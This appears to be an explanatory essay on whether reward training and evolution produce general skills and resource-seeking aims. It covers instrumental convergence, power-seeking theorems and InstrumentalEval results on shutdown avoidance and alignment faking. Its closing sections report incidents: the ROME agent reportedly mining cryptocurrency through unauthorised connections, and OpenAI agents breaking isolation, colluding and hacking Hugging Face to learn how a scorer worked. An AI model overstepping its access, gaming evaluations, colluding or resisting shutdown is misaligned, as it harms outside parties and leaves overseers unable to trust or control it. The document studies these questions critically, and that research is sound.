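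Agents trained by reward can also face changing opponents, as the hide-and-seek agents did. Either method can be used with a static task or one with rivals.

### Selecting bodies that learn

Evolution can also select an agent for how well it learns. Inheritance then determines the agent's starting point, and experience changes its behaviour within its lifetime. In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) evolved simulated bodies and trained a new controller for each one.

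The experiment began with 576 bodies made of a head and limbs. Each body's controller started from random weights and learned by PPO for five million steps. A body's fitness was its average reward near the end of training. In each tournament, the fittest of four bodies produced a mutated child, which inherited the body plan but none of the learned behaviour. Some populations had to cross flat ground, some had to cross uneven ground, and some had to push a box to a target over uneven ground.

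Bodies that evolved with boxes developed forward-reaching arms somewhat like pincers. These arms are inherited and help the bodies handle objects, although pushing the box was part of the task. When Gupta and colleagues trained the ten best bodies from each environment on eight new tasks, the bodies from the box environment beat the bodies from flat ground on seven. The advantage was larger when the controllers had only a fifth of the usual training.

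Learning also became faster, although fitness depended only on reward at the end of training. Within about ten generations, bodies needed half as long to reach a fixed level of reward. Gupta and colleagues call this a morphological Baldwin effect. The Baldwin effect is the idea that evolution can gradually make learned behaviour easier to acquire, or even innate, without parents passing on what they learned.

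Some of this speed may follow directly from higher final performance. If reward rises steadily throughout training, a body that ends up with twice the reward passes any given level in half the time. Average fitness doubled in the box environment and tripled in the other two. Gupta and colleagues also found that better bodies were more stable and used less energy, which they suggest makes them easier to control. Either way, selection for final performance also improved learning speed, which the fitness score didn't measure.

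### Drives as inherited rewards

Evolution can shape both a learner's body and what it finds rewarding. In *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1991) simulated creatures that had to find food and avoid predators. Each creature inherited two networks. One chose its actions and changed with experience. The other stayed fixed for life and rated the creature's current situation. A rise in this rating served as the reward for learning.

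The creatures inherited ratings of how good different situations were, and nobody specified these ratings for them. Creatures that collected enough energy reproduced, so useful ratings spread. A creature that inherited a high rating for being near plants could learn to approach them before it had ever eaten one. Populations that both evolved and learned tended to last longer than populations that only evolved or only learned.

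Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) studied the same idea in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. In their hungry-thirsty experiment, an agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 for every step it isn't hungry. It can't eat while thirsty, and after it drinks, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step.

Drinking contributes nothing to fitness unless the agent goes on to eat. The nearest two corners are at least five moves apart, so an agent that drinks and walks straight to the food has at most about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of arriving before it is thirsty again. An agent that wanders on the way usually arrives too late, so it often drinks without benefiting, which makes the value of drinking hard to learn.

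The researchers used a computer search, rather than simulated evolution, to find the rewards that led to the highest fitness. These rewards were lower when an agent was both hungry and thirsty than when it was only hungry. Agents with these rewards had higher fitness than agents rewarded only for not being hungry, even though thirst did not count towards fitness.

Whether drinking was rewarded depends on the timescale. Across generations, fitness does not reward drinking, because two agents that eat equally often have the same fitness however much they drink. But the learning agent is rewarded directly for drinking during its lifetime. A drive such as thirst works like reward shaping, except that selection over many lifetimes, rather than a designer, supplies the extra reward. This shaping is not necessarily safe, because a drive that fits the ancestors' surroundings can mislead an agent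 in new ones.

An animal that learns to use a stick is poor evidence that a learner can acquire such a skill without intermediate rewards, because the animal may have inherited an interest in handling objects, a preference for certain tastes and a body that makes grasping easy. Selection shaped its species by the coarse criterion of reproductive success, but the animal never learned from that criterion.

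### The case that reward is enough

Silver and colleagues' argument in *Reward is enough* needs three premises, and critics have challenged them in different ways:

1. A single reward can express what counts as success.
2. In a rich environment, earning a lot of that reward requires many abilities.
3. A sufficiently capable learner will acquire those abilities by trying to earn more.

The objection about conflicting objectives in *Scalar reward is not enough* applies to the opening premise. Abel and colleagues (2021) objected more formally in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proving that some tasks have no suitable reward if the reward depends only on the agent's current situation and action.

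Suppose an agent must always turn the same way at junctions, and left and right are equally acceptable. If always turning left and always turning right both earn the maximum reward, then neither direction can be worse at any junction, so an agent that alternates also earns the maximum even though it breaks the rule. Recording the first turn as part of the situation solves this problem. This limit of reward rarely affects tool use, because the final result is usually easy to score.

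The premise about rich environments is plausible for the natural world but less so for any particular simulation. A designer who wants a certain skill to emerge has to make sure there isn't an easier way to earn the reward, as there was in hide-and-seek without walls.

Avida's failure to produce EQU when only EQU was rewarded suggests that learning is the weakest part of the argument. Silver and colleagues can reply that they assume a learner capable of continual improvement. But the stronger that assumption is, the less the argument explains, because much of what we want to know is how a learner gets past steps that bring no improvement.

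Byrnes (2021) raises another difficulty in the post *Reward Is Not Enough*, arguing that different parts of a learning system may need different rewards. For example, the circuits that learn a songbird's song benefit from feedback about the song. A general signal that also reflects food and danger would make it harder to tell which notes were right. This is a good reason to expect that a single reward will often train a system inefficiently, though it doesn't prove that one can never work.

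### Is human evolution a guide?

Humans seem to be the best example of a coarse criterion producing general skill. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and people now build tools to make other tools. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) compares evolution to a training process, and humans to the systems it produces, to argue that selection can also produce agents with goals of their own. People pursue many things other than reproduction and use contraception to avoid it.

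Byrnes objects to this comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He thinks evolution is more like the search for a learning algorithm, while learning within a lifetime is more like training. He expects programmers to write the learning algorithm themselves, doing the work that evolution did for the brain.

Quintin Pope makes a similar distinction in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022). Evolution can change a brain only through the genes that build it, whereas training adjusts a network's weights directly. In a later essay, Pope attributes much of humanity's rapid progress to culture, which let people keep what earlier generations had learned. He argues that AI training has no equivalent bottleneck to remove, so human history is not evidence for a similar sudden jump in AI.

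In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward changes the computations that led to an action, and that this needn't make a trained agent care about reward itself. An arm rewarded for touching targets might come to favour tools, targets or certain movements. Turner's argument is consistent with Hubinger's claim that training can produce unintended goals, but Turner is more doubtful that evolution is a good guide to what those goals will be.

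Byrnes's and Pope's objections about the mechanism are convincing for instrumental skills. A child who picks up a stick has inherited drives and a brain that learns well, so we can infer little from the child's quick success about a network with random weights. A pretrained language model has a head start from human text, so it is more like a person learning from a culture than a species evolving its first tool.

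Human history shows the weaker claim, that selection for reproduction can eventually lead to toolmaking, whatever the mechanism. But to estimate how often this happens, we also have to count the species that never made a tool. Natural selection has acted on every species, and most survive without tools.

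## From particular skills to general aims such as gathering resources

Every species needs energy, whether or not it uses tools. Joining two sticks helps the simulated arm only when a target is far away, but energy, money, computing power, information and access to other systems would help with almost any task.

An agent that gathers wood in Minecraft to make the pickaxe it needs to mine diamonds has a skill for one task. It would have a general aim if it also gathered materials in new games with different goals, before it had a particular use for them. General aims worry AI safety researchers more, because an agent that seeks money or access regardless of its task is likely to come into conflict with people.

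### Why many goals might lead to the same means

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that capable systems with goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. His list of means that are useful for many goals includes survival, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving technology and gaining resources. For example, an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of π could calculate more of them with more computers, and it would stop if someone switched it off.

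Applied to trained systems, the argument has three premises:

1. Some means, such as resources and continued operation, would help an agent reach a wide range of goals.
2. A capable agent with a goal will find those means and pursue them.
3. Training for success produces capable agents with goals.

If all three are true, training for success will tend to produce agents that gather resources, even if nobody rewards them for it. Bostrom's thesis is about intelligent agents in general, so it doesn't establish the premise about training.

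### A tree with three endings

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. A small decision tree shows the idea. An agent can go left to ending A, where it is switched off, or right to a fork that leads to ending B or ending C. It stays at whichever ending it reaches, and only the reward there matters. Suppose the three endings are worth 1, 2 and 3 points in some order:

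| Reward at A | Reward at B | Reward at C | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases, and any three different rewards would give the same result. The right branch contains a copy of the left branch and something more, so swapping the rewards at A and B turns any case that favours left into one that favours right. The proof relies on this kind of symmetry. If 99 of 100 endings lay to the right, going right would be best in 99% of cases.

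Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the highest return the agent could achieve from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent can't change it. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing with the length of the future. If each reward is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, ending A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The fork on the right has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

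The tendency depends on the agent looking ahead. If the agent counted only the next reward, and every state's reward came from the same distribution, neither direction would have an advantage. This fits the MONA experiments, in which agents with a short horizon didn't learn to block the camera.

An action that gains more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

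The larger gap is between optimal policies and trained ones. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents and leave learned policies to later work. A learner may never find an optimal policy, as with the arm and its target at 300 units. Designers also don't pick rewards at random. "Most reward functions" means most of the mathematically possible ones, and the few that companies use could all fall within that majority or all outside it.

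### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Gallow (2024) argues in *Instrumental divergence* that just because something would help an agent doesn't mean the agent will pursue it. Being a billionaire would help most people reach their goals, but few try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Likewise, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way.

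To see what still holds despite this objection, Gallow imagines an agent whose desires we know nothing about. He gives each possible course of events a random value, independent of the others and with the same expected value. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. But with three or more actions, some are more likely than others to be the best, and Gallow finds three such biases.

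The agent favours actions that leave less to chance. If the values of outcomes follow a normal distribution, the spread of an action's expected value is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared outcome probabilities. This square root is 1 for an action with a certain result and about 0.71 for an even chance between two results. The wider spread makes the certain action more likely to have the highest expected value, and also more likely to have the lowest. Gallow doubts that this bias favours self-improvement, since an agent can't easily predict what it will choose once it has become cleverer.

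The agent also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it could choose between *a* and *b* later, but would always choose *a* if it changed its desires now. Keeping its desires leaves two possible outcomes and changing them leaves one, so if the outcomes' values are drawn from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two times in three.

By the same arithmetic, an agent with random desires is more likely to make choices that lead to more choices, as in the tree. If it can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, today's prize has only a one in five chance of being its favourite. But this bias can also lead the agent to risk its survival. Gallow describes a game in which the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so the agent is more likely to play.

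Gallow's distinction between having resources and pursuing them is convincing, but his model counts against convergence partly because the agent may care about the means themselves. In the model, an agent calculating π is as likely to dislike stopping to gather computers as to like it. A reward based only on outcomes gives no weight to the means, so it reinforces gathering wherever gathering raises the success rate. How often that happens depends on the tasks, which neither Gallow nor Turner and colleagues try to survey.

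Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject even the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals, which Gallow had largely accepted. They argue that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue one of its goals, because the goal is no longer its own. When the paper was discussed on the forum LessWrong, one reader replied that developers will probably build systems that judge the future by their present values anyway, because people are roughly like that. This reply doesn't address the argument about rationality, but it matters more for predicting what real systems will do.

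Sharadin (2024) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of two existing kinds of account is adequate.

### InstrumentalEval

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) examined whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios covering six categories of behaviour, including a model avoiding shutdown, copying itself and pretending to share its developers' values. A second language model judges whether each answer shows such behaviour.

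These labels are not very stable. The UK AI Security Institute's *InstrumentalEval*, an independent implementation, compares its results for OpenAI's GPT-4o with a run of the original code. The overall rates were close, at 54% and 57%, but the rate for pretending to share the developers' values was 36% in one run and 64% in the other, a difference of three answers out of 11.

The prompt makes a much larger difference. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added a short instruction to the end of every scenario. One version told the model to put finishing its objective first and keep control of the resources it needed. The other told it to be transparent and accept being overridden, and forbade behaviour such as deception and resisting shutdown. The table shows how often six Qwen3 models gave answers that the judge counted as instrumental:

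| Model | Encouraging instruction | Discouraging instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, text prediction only | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4B, tuned to follow instructions | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4B, tuned for long reasoning | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B, text prediction only | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30B, tuned to follow instructions | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30B, tuned for long reasoning | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The models in the first and fourth rows were trained only to predict text, yet they gave instrumental answers to most scenarios when encouraged, so such answers do not require reward training. The text these models learned from presumably includes many stories and essays about machines that resist being switched off. Further training made the models respond more strongly to both instructions, which looks more like improved instruction-following than a stronger tendency to seek resources.

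Both columns depend on an added instruction, so they don't show what each kind of training does by default. The judge also counts answers that merely endorse a plan to avoid shutdown, even though the model has taken no action to avoid it.

### Training in flawed environments

To show that training causes a behaviour, researchers need to compare a model before and after training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes experiments that come closer to this comparison. Language models were trained by reinforcement learning in four games, each with a built-in flaw, and they often learned to exploit the flaw for more reward without being told to. In one game the flaw let the model tamper with its reward, and in another it involved the model evaluating itself.

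This is good evidence that reward training can teach models to use loopholes. But each loophole raised the reward in its own game, so exploiting it is a skill for that game, like joining tools. To test for a general aim, researchers could train a model on many tasks in which extra computing time or access raises the success rate, then give it new tasks with different goals. If the model acquired computing time or access before knowing whether they would help, and the same model before reward training did not, the training would be the likely cause.

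### The ROME agent

*Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with Alibaba, reports a case that looks much more like resource gathering. The team was building ROME, a language-model agent for programming, when a firewall raised alarms about its training servers. According to the logs, an agent had made unauthorised connections outside its test environment and used the servers' processors to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested or needed for the tasks. The developers describe both as instrumental side effects of tool use under reinforcement learning, and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case to convergent instrumental goals.

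The developers don't show that mining helped the agent do its tasks or earn more reward, although money and computing power are standard examples of things that help with any goal. If mining didn't help, it wasn't instrumental, and it may have slowed training by taking processors away. They also report no comparison with the model before reinforcement learning, the obvious way to test their explanation.

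Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, raised a different doubt. The account appears in the part of the paper about preparing training data, so the agent responsible may have been one of the stronger models that produced examples for ROME to imitate. In that case, ROME's own reward training could not have caused the behaviour. The paper is unclear on this point, because the developers also say they matched the alarms to records from reinforcement learning. Even if the agent was ROME, it had already learned from a huge number of other models' recorded actions before its reward training began.

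The same discussion quotes a later statement, attributed to Alibaba, that the model had been asked to investigate unusually high processor use on a server and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create something suspicious to find. On this account, the task itself prompted the simulated mining. The statement also says that everything happened inside an isolated environment, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of outside connections and repeated alarms over several runs. Because the two accounts conflict and there is no comparison model, the ROME case is weak evidence for any general aim.

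### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 is far better documented. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

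These agents sought information, access and allies, which appear useful for many goals, but their purpose was much narrower. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce correct answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got those answers. Hundreds of agents with different tasks shared this obstacle, so a way around it would have helped them all. This shows that agents can find a means common to many tasks, at least when one scorer marks them all, but not that they would seek access whatever their goal.

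The test explains much of what the agents did. They had instructions to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face, and many of those that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible by mistake. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the hardest 22%. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that impossible tasks are well known to provoke cheating and that this test should be withdrawn.

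An impossible task explains why an agent would look for another route, but not why it would attack an outside company rather than give up. Some agents refused to take part, including one that recognised the activity as malicious. But SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reported that about 90% of the agents active on the message board when the attack began joined in. Of those that joined, 95% ran an internal model that METR calls highly persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models lacked their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

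Reward training is a plausible cause of the persistence, because a model rewarded only when it eventually succeeds should learn to keep trying. It is harder to explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A reward for individual success would discourage this unless the agents thought they had little to lose, and some did believe that the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did next.

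The investigation can't establish how much reward training contributed, because it excluded earlier incidents from training and METR could not run the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for investigations into how the motives behind such incidents arise from training and deployment. An investigator could give the same tasks, with and without the impossible ones, to versions of the model saved before and after reward training. If only the later versions attacked outside systems, and did so even when every task was solvable, the test setting would not adequately explain the attacks.
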